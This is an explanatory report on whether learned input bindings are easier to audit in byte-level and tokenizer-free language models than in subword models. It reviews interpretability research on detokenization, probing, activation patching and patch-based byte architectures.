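# Are input bindings easier to audit in byte-level and tokenizer-free language models?

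## What is an input binding, and what would auditing one require?

A language model is a program trained to predict text. It works with lists of numbers, so it has to convert written characters into numbers that represent what the characters mean. An input binding is one part of that conversion, the learned link between a piece of input text and the model's internal representation of that text's meaning. Auditing a binding means finding it, stating what it links, and checking by intervention that the model relies on it.

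Most language models take in text through a tokenizer, a program that cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list. Fewer models have no such list and take in the raw bytes in which computers store text. Whether bindings are easier to audit in these byte-level models depends on how each kind of model turns text into numbers and on what "easier" means.

### From text to numbers

A byte is one of 256 values. Nearly all text on the web is in UTF-8, which encodes each character in one to four bytes. English letters take one. Van der Goot (2026), in *From Bytes to Subwords*, compares the word for "children" in three languages. Danish *børn* has four characters and five bytes, because *ø* takes two. Ukrainian *діти* has four characters and eight bytes. Chinese 孩子们 has three characters and nine bytes, and none of those bytes means anything by itself.

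*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) describes a tokenizer as cutting raw text into the units that a model reads and writes. This happens before the text reaches the model. The tokenizer draws these units from a list called the vocabulary. They are subword tokens, often whole words and often parts of words. The vocabulary is usually built with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones. BPE is nearly universal in the field. Van der Goot collected the tokenizers of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that BPE was used by every model with a size in billions of parameters in its name, a rough sign of a recent text generator.

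The term "byte-level" can be misleading. Van der Goot counted 180 "byte-level BPE" tokenizers, which start building their vocabulary from bytes instead of characters but still end with a fixed vocabulary of subwords. In this report, a byte-level model is one with no subword vocabulary.

For each item of its vocabulary a model stores one learned vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write this embedding table as a matrix $W_E$ with one row per vocabulary item. Leaving aside information about word order, the token $t_i$ at position $i$ enters the model as

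$$x_i^0 = W_E[t_i]$$

which is a plain lookup: find the row, copy it out. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. In the standard design, the transformer, a layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text (in most text generators, only earlier ones), and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. The vector at a given layer and position is an activation.

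Researchers examine activations with probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to test what information they contain, such as whether a word is a noun. In an intervention, researchers change an activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates interventions with two prompts. A model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves an activation from the first run, substitutes it for the corresponding activation in the second, and lets the model finish. If the answer shifts from "Rome" to "Paris", that activation was enough, in that context, to produce the different answer. If nothing changes, the relevant information was somewhere else.

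### Two meanings of "binding"

"Input binding" is not a standard term. In language model research, "binding" usually means keeping track, within one passage, of which attribute belongs to which thing. In the main task of *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), a passage places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model is asked where Bob lives. Feng and Steinhardt concluded that the models mark the two halves of each pair with a shared label, a "binding ID", in their activations. Later work has complicated the account of how a model then retrieves the right partner. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, reports a mixture of three mechanisms, only one of which relies on position.

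The model has to form that kind of binding anew for each passage, because training didn't determine where Alice lives. An input binding is learned in training and stored in the weights. For example, one links the letters of "Thailand" to whatever the model uses to represent Thailand. Context still matters, since "bank" can lead to money or to a river, so anyone who claims to have found an input binding also has to specify the contexts in which it holds.

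### One word in two models

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) uses "unhappiness" as its example of a word that a BPE tokenizer may split badly, into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then receives three numbers, each giving one piece's position in the vocabulary, and uses them to look up three vectors. None of these is a vector for "unhappiness", because the word has no row in the embedding table. None is a vector for "happy" either, though most English speakers would say that part carries the meaning.

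ByT5, a family of byte models from Google, instead takes UTF-8 bytes directly as input, and its embedding table needs only 256 rows for the byte values and three for special markers (Xue, Barua and colleagues, *ByT5*, 2021). The word "unhappiness" becomes eleven bytes. Since *n*, *p* and *s* each occur twice, the model fetches eight different vectors, and it would fetch the same vector for *p* in "pepper" or in a line of Python.

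| | Subword model | Byte model |
|---|---|---|
| Units received for "unhappiness" | un, h, appiness | u, n, h, a, p, p, i, n, e, s, s |
| Positions to process | 3 | 11 |
| What has a learned vector before any layer runs | each of the three pieces | each of the eight byte values |
| A vector for the whole word at that point | no | no |
| A vector for a common word such as "cats" at that point | yes, if "cats" is a single token | no |

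Both models, then, process "unhappiness" in much the same way. Their layers have to combine several units into the word, which researchers call detokenization in models with a tokenizer. The binding, if there is one, links that sequence of units to an activation deeper in the model.

They differ on common words. "Cats" is a single token in the vocabulary Kaplan and colleagues worked with, so it has its own row in the embedding matrix, and that row is the first half of a binding. The layers then change that vector, so the row alone doesn't determine what the model does with cats, but it is a labelled place to start. It is hard to guess from familiarity alone how many words have their own row. Lincroft and colleagues note that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

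Xue and colleagues matched ByT5, a byte-level model, in size to mT5, a multilingual model with a subword vocabulary. At the "Base" size of 582 million parameters, the input table and its counterpart at the output made up 66% of mT5's parameters and 0.1% of ByT5's. They describe the switch to bytes as moving word representations from the vocabulary matrix into the layers, and they expect this to help the model generalise across related forms such as "book" and "books". For an auditor, it also moves those representations from labelled rows into unlabelled weights.

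### Five tests

No published standard defines when a binding counts as auditable. The following tests are this report's own, and someone else might reasonably set different criteria.

1. The input units can be listed.
2. A given text always enters the model in the same form.
3. The place where the meaning forms, a layer and a position, can be found.
4. An intervention at that place changes the model's behaviour as the claimed binding predicts.
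5. A person can read the result.

Tokenizers do well on the first test. Anyone can open the vocabulary, and Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) advertises tokenizers that users can inspect, with the trained vocabulary kept separate from the rest of the design. Byte-level models pass even more easily, but a complete list of the 256 byte values doesn't show which words or concepts a model can represent, so passing this test means little on its own. The test is more demanding for models that group bytes into patches, because patches don't come from a fixed list.

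The second test is whether there is a single binding to audit. If the layers can receive "unhappiness" split one way in one sentence and another way in the next, a finding about the first split may not apply to the second.

The third takes more work than the first two. In a model of 24 layers, with one activation per layer at each position, the three tokens of "unhappiness" give 72 activations to search, and its eleven bytes give 264. That ratio, about 3.7 bytes per token, is close to the average of 4.1 that Xue and colleagues counted across mT5's multilingual training text, where languages ranged from 2.5 for Maltese to 9.0 for Khmer.

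Probes are the usual tool for such a search, but they can recover information that the model never uses. Zhang and colleagues write that "Decodability is not causality", and rank probing as weak evidence for any claim about what drives a model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the probing studies published between 2016 and 2019, which found many kinds of information in activations but left open what can be concluded from its presence.

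This is why the fourth test is needed, and it should carry the most weight. Feng and Steinhardt's experiment shows what passing it looks like, although they studied the other kind of binding. They estimated the vectors that mark the first and second pair in a passage, using a LLaMA model of about 30 billion parameters. Then they switched the marks on the two attributes, which should make the model give Alice's answer for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Accuracy on questions about the first person fell from 0.99 to 0.00. When they also switched the marks on the people, so that the pairs matched again, accuracy returned to 0.97. Switching in random vectors instead left it at 0.98. This control matters as much as the drop to 0.00, because nearly any model will misbehave if its activations are damaged enough. The result counts as a pass because the predicted change broke the answers, the compensating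 change restored them, and an arbitrary change had almost no effect.

An intervention of this sort also makes the claim falsifiable. Barez and colleagues report a growing demand in the field for falsifiable claims and reproducible results. Each intervention normally requires its own run of the model, so a thorough sweep over 264 activations takes more than three times as much computing time as one over 72. Zhang and colleagues add that replacing activations can itself introduce artifacts.

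As for the fifth test, the most common way of making an activation readable is the logit lens. It takes the matrix $W_U$ that a model uses at its final layer to score possible next tokens, and applies it early, to an activation $z$ from somewhere in the middle:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(z W_U)$$

The result is a ranking of vocabulary items, and the experimenter reads the top few. This requires no extra training, but a person must be able to interpret the items.

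### Two opposed expectations

One might expect input bindings to be clearer without a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary hides spelling because the model receives a token's number instead of its letters. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) write in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* that subword methods such as BPE also often misalign with linguistic structure. Splitting "happiness" into "h" and "appiness" is one example. Xue and colleagues point out that a typo, a capital letter or a different ending can completely change a word's tokens, so two spellings that look almost alike to a person may share no tokens. In a byte sequence, one wrong letter changes only the bytes for that letter.

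Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) state this expectation explicitly in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*. They list "lack of meaning and interpretability" among tokenization's drawbacks, and interpretability among the benefits of H-Net, their model that learns how to group bytes. Their evidence for this benefit is pictures of where the learned boundaries fall, which they judge to mark out coherent units. But a boundary in a sensible place shows only which bytes the model grouped, not what representation the group leads to or whether the model's behaviour depends on it. The pictures therefore bear on the third and fifth tests but not on the fourth.

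One could instead expect removing the vocabulary to make auditing harder, because the vocabulary is the only index of inputs that a person can read. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Byte Language Models* that working directly on bytes eliminates explicit text abstractions, which leaves the model to build its own. The abstractions it builds have no labels. The logit lens is also less informative at the output of a model that predicts bytes, because it ranks only byte values. Learning that the top candidate is *n* gives very little evidence about whether the activation stands for "unhappiness".

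This second argument can overstate the vocabulary's value as an index. *LatentLens* (2026), a study of how language models represent images, found that logit-lens readouts often include word fragments, punctuation and symbols that cannot be displayed. Image inputs are a hard case for a method built on text, but a vocabulary that contains fragments such as "appiness" is still not a clean dictionary of concepts.

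The two expectations conflict less than they first appear to. The first is mainly about the form in which the model receives text and the second is about whether anyone can name what they find, so a byte model could do better on one and worse on the other. Neither applies to the fourth test, because swapping an activation works the same way at a byte position as at a token position, provided the experimenter has found the right position.

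## How do models with a tokenizer turn pieces into words?

When a word has no row of its own, a subword vocabulary lists only its pieces, which can be useless for working out what the word means. Llama-2-7B's tokenizer, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east (*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson et al., 2024). The tokenizer also splits words differently depending on capitalization, turning "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four.

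Models handle words split into several tokens well enough that their layers must be combining the pieces into a representation of the whole word. Researchers now know roughly where this happens, but they agree less about how.

### The word appears at its last piece

In most text generators, a position cannot draw on later ones, so the last token of a word is the first place where all its pieces are available. Feucht and colleagues point out that after "Space", the text could still continue with "Needle", "Jam" or "Station".

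In a 2025 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether activations at the last token differ between words and gibberish. They took 10,000 English words that Llama2-7B's tokenizer splits into two to four tokens, and shuffled the pieces to make nonwords, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple probe labelled each held-out activation by its four nearest neighbours. It did little better than chance in the first few layers and reached 89% accuracy at layer 13 of 32. At the second-to-last token of longer words it managed only 61%, although those tokens follow the tokens before them just as regularly, so familiar sequences alone don't explain the result. The probe's mistakes also make sense, such as classing "Unitarianism" as gibberish and "nonwith" as a word.

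To test whether a model identifies which word the pieces form, and not only that they form a word, Kaplan and colleagues took words that have their own row in the input embedding table and split them on purpose, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". The correct row was therefore known in advance. They fed in each split word after 100 tokens of its original context, took the activation at the last piece in each layer, and looked for the closest row in the table. This is the logit lens with the input table in place of the output matrix, because the aim is to identify the word just read, not the next one. In Llama2-7B, the match rate began to climb after layer 4, peaked above 80% around layer 15, and then declined. For 93.2% of the words, the closest row was the correct one in at least one layer. When the splits came from typos, the match rate peaked at only about 40%.

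Words that the tokenizer normally splits have no row of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a new prompt and has the model express it in words. The prompt was "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the last token's activation in place of X. If the model then wrote out all the original tokens, that one vector was enough to identify the word. This worked for 64% of words with activations from layers 5 to 7, and for 77.4% with an activation from at least one layer. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that the model has no stored representation of the other 22.6%, though the prompt may also have failed to elicit some representations that do exist.

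However, a vector that held only a word's spelling would be enough to repeat the word without knowing its meaning. Their experiment with capital cities is better evidence about meaning. They split single-token country names in two and asked for the capital, which Llama2-7B got right 88% of the time (95% without the split). When they zeroed the feed-forward outputs that decoded as the country's name, which occurred in about 5% of layers, accuracy fell to 41%. Zeroing the same number of random feed-forward outputs reduced it to 74%, so some of the drop comes from removing any outputs at all, but the targeted removal lowered accuracy more than three times as much. This result comes closer than anything else in their paper to passing the fourth test.

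They also added the recovered vectors to the vocabulary as new rows. After a short training run that adjusted only the new entries, Llama2-7B predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly on Wikipedia text, compared with 52.2% for the original model. New rows made by averaging the pieces' old rows gave 47.3%. For an auditor, this amounts to labeling a binding found inside the layers.

### The pieces fade

In 2024, Feucht and colleagues studied what happens to information about individual tokens at this same position. They trained linear probes to predict the current token, the three before it and the next one from a single activation in Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B. They then tested the probes on prompts about known subjects, such as *Star Wars*. At the last token of a subject's name, the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers, which did not happen at other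 tokens. The same drop occurred at the last token of multi-token words in Wikipedia articles.

Feucht and colleagues interpret this erasure as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole word. The evidence is indirect, because their probes never read out the word itself, and a linear probe can fail to detect information that the activation still holds in another form.

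They turned the effect into a score for any stretch of text from token $p$ to token $q$, with $n$ tokens in all:

$$\psi = \frac{d_0(q) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\left[\,w_1(t)\,d_1(t) + w_2(t)\,d_2(t)\,\right]}{2n+1}$$

Here $d_k(t)$ is the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at position $t$ assigns to the correct token $k$ places back. The weight $w_k(t)$ is +1 if that token lies inside the stretch and −1 if it lies outside. A stretch scores highly when the probability drops for its own tokens but not for neighbouring ones.

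Splitting 500 Wikipedia articles into the highest-scoring stretches produced a list of about 1,800 implicit vocabulary items for Llama-2-7B and 900 for Llama-3-8B. Multi-token words and named entities made up 44.9% of the Llama-2-7B items and 5% of the Llama-3-8B items. Llama-3-8B has a tokenizer vocabulary four times larger, and a larger share of its list consisted of phrases such as "gold medalists" and bits of code. The method gives a very incomplete inventory because it found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. Nobody can say how many of the odd-looking items are mistakes, because there is no independent list of what a model treats as a unit.

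*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, provides evidence that later parts of the model use the information at a word's last token. The researchers looked for attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) that copy whole words. Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", so a head that raises the probability of "ax" before the model has reached "w" is probably copying the entire word. The heads that did this tended to attend to the last token of the word they were copying. Disabling them made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but did not impair verbatim copying. Disabling the heads that copy token by token left the model unable to repeat nonsense strings and made it paraphrase sentences that it would otherwise have copied exactly.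 This separation was clear in three of the four models and less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

### How the layers do it

Kaplan and colleagues describe detokenization as two steps, in which attention gathers the earlier pieces into the last position and feed-forward networks then retrieve the word from what they have stored. In 5,571 two-token words, the last token attended to the first much more strongly than ordinary words attend to their neighbours, but only in layers 1 and 2 (counting from zero). In later layers, it attended to the first token less strongly than ordinary words do to their neighbours. The feed-forward outputs began to match the whole word a few layers before the full activation did. When Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and zeroed the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, the share of words they could read from the activation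 fell from 85% to 18%, while zeroing random outputs had almost no effect.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two steps by comparing words that share a piece. Llama2-7B assembles "poor" well from "po" and "or", but it fails to assemble "error" from "err" and "or". The last piece is identical, so the difference must come through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the layer 1 attention output at "or" from the successful run into the failed one, then measured how far the activation near the end of the model moved towards the one that "poor" produces as a single token. Over 6,409 such pairs, the copy closed 53% of the gap on average, more than copying any other single component. In a control with ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", which have no word to assemble, the same kind of copy closed 6.2%. With pairs that share the first piece instead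 ("folder" and "food", both starting with "fo"), copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap and copying the layer 1 feed-forward output closed 53%.

This supports the order that Kaplan and colleagues proposed, but Busigin and Pinter reject the idea that the network looks words up. When they scaled the feed-forward output up from zero to its normal strength, the match with the whole word improved smoothly, and they conclude that the network composes the word instead of retrieving a stored entry. That inference looks weak, because scaling acts on whatever the network has already produced, so a retrieved entry could give the same smooth curve. The two accounts are also more similar than they sound, because Kaplan and colleagues describe their lexicon as a "soft" one that combines several vectors.

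A larger mismatch concerns the layer at which the word forms. For a word in two pieces, Busigin and Pinter found that the activation after layer 2 carries enough to close 80% of the gap, whereas the nearest-row readout peaks around layer 15. Both results can be right, because an activation can determine which word the model ends up with well before it resembles that word's row in the table. An auditor who relies on the nearest row will therefore place the binding at too late a layer.

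Words split into more pieces need more layers, but only a few more. Six-piece words reached the 80% mark by layer 6, with the middle pieces passing information along. Across twelve models, the depth varied with how the model encodes word order. Models with rotary encoding, which builds relative distance into attention, took 1 to 5 layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position took 5 to 10. A split that looks sensible can still fail. Llama2-7B handles "ad" plus "vanced" well, but after "advance" plus "d" it predicts continuations such as "raft", as if the "d" had started a new word.

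All of these measurements require the whole word to exist as a single token for comparison. Busigin and Pinter therefore had to leave out the rare words and names that the tokenizer actually splits, which are the ones an auditor would most want to check.

### Reading the weights without running the model

Every experiment so far depends on somebody's choice of text. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, avoided this by working from the weights of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. The input to its first layer is just a token vector $e$ plus a position vector $p$. The score that decides how strongly a head at position $i$ attends to position $j$ therefore expands into separate terms:

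$$s_{i,j} = \frac{e_i W e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{p_i W p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \text{four further terms}$$

$W$ is a matrix that belongs to the head, and each $\sigma$ comes from the model's normalisation step. The leading term measures the affinity between two tokens, and anyone can compute it for every pair in the vocabulary without running the model on any text. With "iens" as the current token, head 7 scores "sap" (as in "sapiens") highest of 50,257 candidates and "Al" (as in "Aliens") second. For "Jackson", its top candidates include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The position-dependent terms add a preference for nearby tokens, so all the terms together favour tokens that are both close and likely to belong with the current one.

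Kamoda and colleagues then checked how well each head's affinities pick out pairs that often occur together in web text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored 0.88, while Head 1, which mostly matches a token with itself, scored 0.40.

The table of affinities covers more than tests on chosen inputs can. It includes about 2.5 billion pairs, including ones nobody thought to try, and doesn't depend on a sample of sentences. But it leaves out nearly all of the computation that follows. A high score shows that a head tends to attend from "iens" back to "sap", but not what the model then builds at "iens" or whether any answer depends on it. The expansion is this clean only in the first layer, because later layers receive vectors that already depend on context. It also relies on the way GPT-2 encodes positions. Kamoda and colleagues add that they can't yet explain how the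 model switches the mechanism off for words that need no assembly.

### Feeding a subword model single letters

The preprint *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing these models on byte-like input. Yang and colleagues bypassed the tokenizer's usual cuts and fed text one character at a time to three models, with no retraining, using four sets of questions on science and common sense. Because the models had learned from ordinary tokens, one might expect them to fail badly.

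| Model, on the ARC-Easy questions | Accuracy with normal tokens | Change with single characters | Highest recovery score in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 72.2% |

The recovery score measures how many of the text's normal tokens can be read back out of a layer. Yang and colleagues decoded the activation at each character with the model's output matrix and kept the top five vocabulary items. They then pooled these over the whole text. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tokens the text would normally have and $\mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}$ the pool at layer $\ell$, then

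$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

This measure is lenient because it counts a token wherever it appears in the text. Counting a token only when it appeared at one of its own letters lowered the scores slightly but did not change the pattern across layers.

The table shows that the models do rebuild words from letters, but the peak score is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. Qwen and Llama recover about the same share of tokens, but Llama loses roughly fifteen times as much accuracy. Timing seems to matter more. Gemma recovers most tokens in its early layers, while Qwen and Llama recover about a quarter early on and most of the rest in the middle and late layers. Within a family, the larger models recover more in the early layers and lose less accuracy. On the same questions, Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7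 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. This pattern doesn't hold between families. Mistral-7B's recovery curve resembles that of Qwen's 7-billion model, but Mistral lost 58.4 points, and Yang and colleagues found no architectural feature that explains why.

Word length matters as well, especially for Qwen, which recovered 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with five or more.

To find out whether the models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed them. For a token $t$ with vector $w_t$ in the output matrix, they changed the activation $h_j$ at each of its letters:

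$$h_j \leftarrow h_j - \langle h_j, w_t\rangle\, w_t$$

If $w_t$ has length one, this deletes the part of the activation that points towards $t$ and keeps the rest. They applied it from some starting layer through to the last. Accuracy fell substantially in all three models when they started early, but changed little when they started late. In Qwen and Llama, this means that accuracy depends mostly on the small share of words recovered early. The model can lose the much larger share recovered later with almost no loss of accuracy, so most of what the decoder finds in those later layers is no longer needed for the answer.

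Lower accuracy is still weak evidence of a specific mechanism, because deleting a direction at every letter of a text might reduce accuracy for other reasons. The natural comparison would be to remove random directions of the same size, similar to Feng and Steinhardt's use of random vectors.

In a more specific experiment, Yang and colleagues blocked attention among the letters of the same token but not between different words. Accuracy fell sharply when they blocked it from the early layers onwards, and much less when they blocked it only from later layers. Blocking it in only the first five layers lowered recovery scores for every model and every set of questions.

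In one example, a model asked letter by letter for the capital of France gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. When attention was blocked only among the letters of "France", "Paris" dropped to 0.18, just ahead of "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model still had the rest of the question and produced capital cities, but it no longer identified the country. This is a single example, and it breaks a binding without replacing it. To pass the fourth test fully, an intervention would have to make the model answer "Rome" by giving the letters of "France" the representation of Italy.

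### What carries over to byte models

Like byte models, subword models assemble words inside their layers, and the better ones can do it even from single letters, without any training for the task. If an auditor objects to byte models because their words form somewhere in the layers, the same objection applies to "northeastern" in Llama-2-7B.

The evidence from single letters is limited as a guide to byte models, though. Gemma and Qwen were trained with most common words as single tokens, so when given letters, they could recover a whole-word representation they had already learned. A byte model has to develop its own, and finding where it does so requires experiments on byte models. Yang and colleagues list byte-level input among the cases they didn't cover.

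The methods for finding where a model assembles words transfer to byte-level models more easily than the results do. Blocking attention within a word and swapping activations both work at byte positions too. The table that Kamoda and colleagues computed would shrink to 256 by 256, although a pair of bytes is rarely a word. Identifying what the model has assembled is harder. Kaplan and colleagues' nearest-row search and the recovery score both produce a list of vocabulary items, and Busigin and Pinter need the single-token version of a word as their reference. Patchscopes is the main exception, because it only requires the model to write the word out.

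Even in models with a vocabulary, vocabulary readouts fall short when a concept takes more than one token. In the preprint *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) describe a point where Llama-3.1-8B should be representing "black hole", but the readout ranks "black" only eighth. They propose putting the candidate phrase into a fixed sentence, running the model, and building a reference vector from the activations that follow the phrase. To test this, they split 500 single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and tried to match each reference vector to the right word. They succeeded 98.0% to 99.8% of the time across five models, compared with at most 66.8% for vectors made from the fragments.

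The phrase needs no row for this, though the method uses single-token words for calibration. Finding the phrase is harder. Gong and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 questions that only hint at a concept. When they supplied the right phrase as a candidate, the method ranked it in the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of the questions. That fell to 23.1% to 61.9% when the method had to generate its own candidates, starting from vocabulary tokens, which a byte model doesn't have.

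## What takes the place of the vocabulary in byte-level and patch-based models?

Strictly speaking, a byte model does have a vocabulary. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that UTF-8 acts as the tokenizer and the 256 byte values are the vocabulary, which makes the label "tokenizer-free" slightly misleading. Byte models drop the list of words and word pieces, each with its own embedding row, so another component has to take over its role. In the simplest designs the ordinary layers do this, and there is no dedicated component to inspect. The Byte Latent Transformer adds a table of about three million rows, and Bolmo keeps the subword table of the model it was built from.

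### Models that process every byte

Flat byte models, such as ByT5 and the 2024 text generator MambaByte, run all of their layers at every byte position. An auditor who read every row of either model's embedding table would learn almost nothing about words, because each row represents a single byte and is the same wherever that byte occurs. At most, comparing rows might show that the model separates digits from letters.

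The only place left to look for a word's representation is the activations, one per layer at each byte. In most subword text generators, that representation cannot form before the model reads the word's last piece, which narrows the search to one position. ByT5's encoder is bidirectional, as Hwang and colleagues note, so the search cannot be narrowed this way. A vector for "unhappiness" could form at the *u*, at the final *s*, or at several letters at once.

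MambaByte reads from left to right, so the last byte of a word is again the earliest place where the whole word is available. It is a state space model, so instead of using attention to look back at stored positions, it carries a fixed-size summary forward from byte to byte. An experimenter therefore can't block attention among the letters of "France", as Yang and colleagues did in subword models. The experimenter could swap the summary, but it covers all the preceding text, so the swap would change much more than one word.

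Flat models also perform poorly for the computation they use. Hwang and colleagues trained several designs with the same data and computing budget and compared them in bits per byte, which is prediction loss divided by the number of bytes (lower is better). A subword transformer with 760 million parameters reached 0.756, MambaByte 0.845 and a plain byte transformer 0.859. The two byte models had only about 200 million parameters each, because running every layer at every byte used up the budget. Most recent designs group the bytes first for this reason.

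### Patches, and the simplest ways to cut them

A patch, which some papers call a chunk, is a run of consecutive bytes that a model treats as one unit. *Scratchpad Patching* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. A small local encoder turns bytes into vectors, a grouping step combines these into one vector per patch, and a large global model does most of the computation on the patches. The model then maps the results back to byte positions, adds the encoder's output, and passes the sum to a small local decoder that predicts the next byte.

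Patch-based models give an auditor patch boundaries and patch vectors to inspect, which flat byte-level models lack. The boundaries show which bytes the model grouped, and the vectors are a natural place to look for whole words.

MegaByte, from 2023, cuts text at fixed intervals, for example every four bytes. "The cats" becomes "The " and "cats", but "my cats" becomes "my c" and "ats". Anyone can work out the boundaries in advance, and they carry no information about the text. The patch vectors are also easy to understand. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) reports that MegaByte forms them by joining the representations of the individual bytes end to end. The global model alone then has to recognise each word, even when it arrives as "c" and "ats".

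SpaceByte, from 2024, starts a new patch after any "space-like" byte. Pagnoni and colleagues describe a space-like byte as any byte that is not a Latin letter, a digit or a UTF-8 continuation byte (the second or later byte of a multi-byte character). They add that every patch must contain at least one byte that isn't space-like. An auditor can check this rule by hand. On English text, the rule produces patches of about six bytes, mostly single words.

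Outside English, the rule can split characters. The first byte of *ø* counts as space-like because it is neither a Latin letter, as the rule defines one, nor a continuation byte. Applied literally, the rule therefore cuts the Danish *børn* in the middle of its second letter. It also splits every Chinese character, and a typical patch consists of the last two bytes of one character and the first byte of the next, which is unreadable even though the rule itself is fully readable. Measurements by Hwang and colleagues are consistent with this reading. With the space-like rule, they counted an average of 3.4 bytes per patch in Chinese, where a character takes three.

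### Boundaries from uncertainty

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), a family of models from Meta with up to 8 billion parameters, places boundaries where the next byte is hard to predict. The idea is that the start of a word is usually hard to predict and the rest often isn't. In the answer to "Who composed the Magic Flute?", for instance, the *M* of "Mozart" is harder to predict than the letters after it.

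A separate small language model estimates the difficulty. For each position $i$, it assigns a probability $p_e$ to every byte value $v$, given the bytes before it. The uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities:

$$H(x_i) = -\sum_{v} p_e(x_i = v \mid x_{<i}) \,\log p_e(x_i = v \mid x_{<i})$$

Pagnoni and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign, which would make every value zero or negative, but their thresholds only make sense with the minus sign included. With natural logarithms, $H$ is 0 when the small model gives one byte a probability of 1, about 0.69 when it splits the probability equally between two bytes, and about 5.5 when it splits it equally among all 256.

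They tried two rules for turning entropy into boundaries. Under the global rule, a new patch starts wherever the entropy exceeds a fixed threshold:

$$H(x_t) > \theta_g$$

Under the relative rule, it starts wherever the entropy jumps from one byte to the next:

$$H(x_t) - H(x_{t-1}) > \theta_r$$

In an example with the global rule, the *G* and the first *e* of "George R.R. Martin" are both above the threshold, and everything after them is easy to predict. So the name enters the global model as two patches, "G" and "eorge R.R. Martin".

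An auditor can list the boundaries for any text by running the small model. Explaining them is harder, because that model is a transformer with 100 million parameters and 14 layers, nearly as large as the GPT-2 that Kamoda and colleagues analyzed. A lookup table would be more transparent, and Pagnoni and colleagues note that one can replace the small model if it looks back over only a few bytes. With a context of two bytes, the table would need 65,536 entries, and a person could check any boundary against it. But they also found that BLT performs better when the small model sees more context.

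The threshold is a setting, not a learned weight, so it can be changed after training. Pagnoni and colleagues lowered it from 0.6 to 0.1 when running the 8-billion-parameter model because this improved results on their tests. The model then processes shorter patches with the same weights. An audit of BLT has to record the model, the threshold and the surrounding text, because the entropies depend on that text.

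### Is there a row for "cats"?

BLT's local encoder begins with the same kind of table as ByT5, with one row per byte value. It then adds hash n-gram embeddings, which are learned vectors for short strings of bytes. At each position the model takes the strings of three to eight bytes that end there:

$$g_{i,n} = \{b_{i-n+1}, \ldots, b_i\}, \qquad n = 3, \ldots, 8$$

At the *s* in "the cats", these are "ats", "cats", " cats", "e cats", "he cats" and "the cats". Each length $n$ has its own table $E_n$, and a hash function turns the string into a row number. The model adds the six rows to the vector $x_i$ for the byte itself:

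$$e_i = x_i + \sum_{n=3}^{8} E_n\big(\mathrm{Hash}(g_{i,n})\big)$$

and then divides by seven, the number of vectors in the sum.

A model with no vocabulary therefore still has a row for "cats" before any layer runs. Unlike a vocabulary entry, that row is also used by other strings. Pagnoni and colleagues report 500,000 hashes. Judging by how they lay out their other experiments, this means 500,000 rows for each of the six lengths. There are $256^n$ possible strings of $n$ bytes, so most strings have to share a row.

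| String length | Possible byte strings | Average per row | Strings of lowercase letters and spaces | Average per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.8 million | 34 | 19,683 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 4.3 billion | 8,590 | 531,441 | 1.1 |
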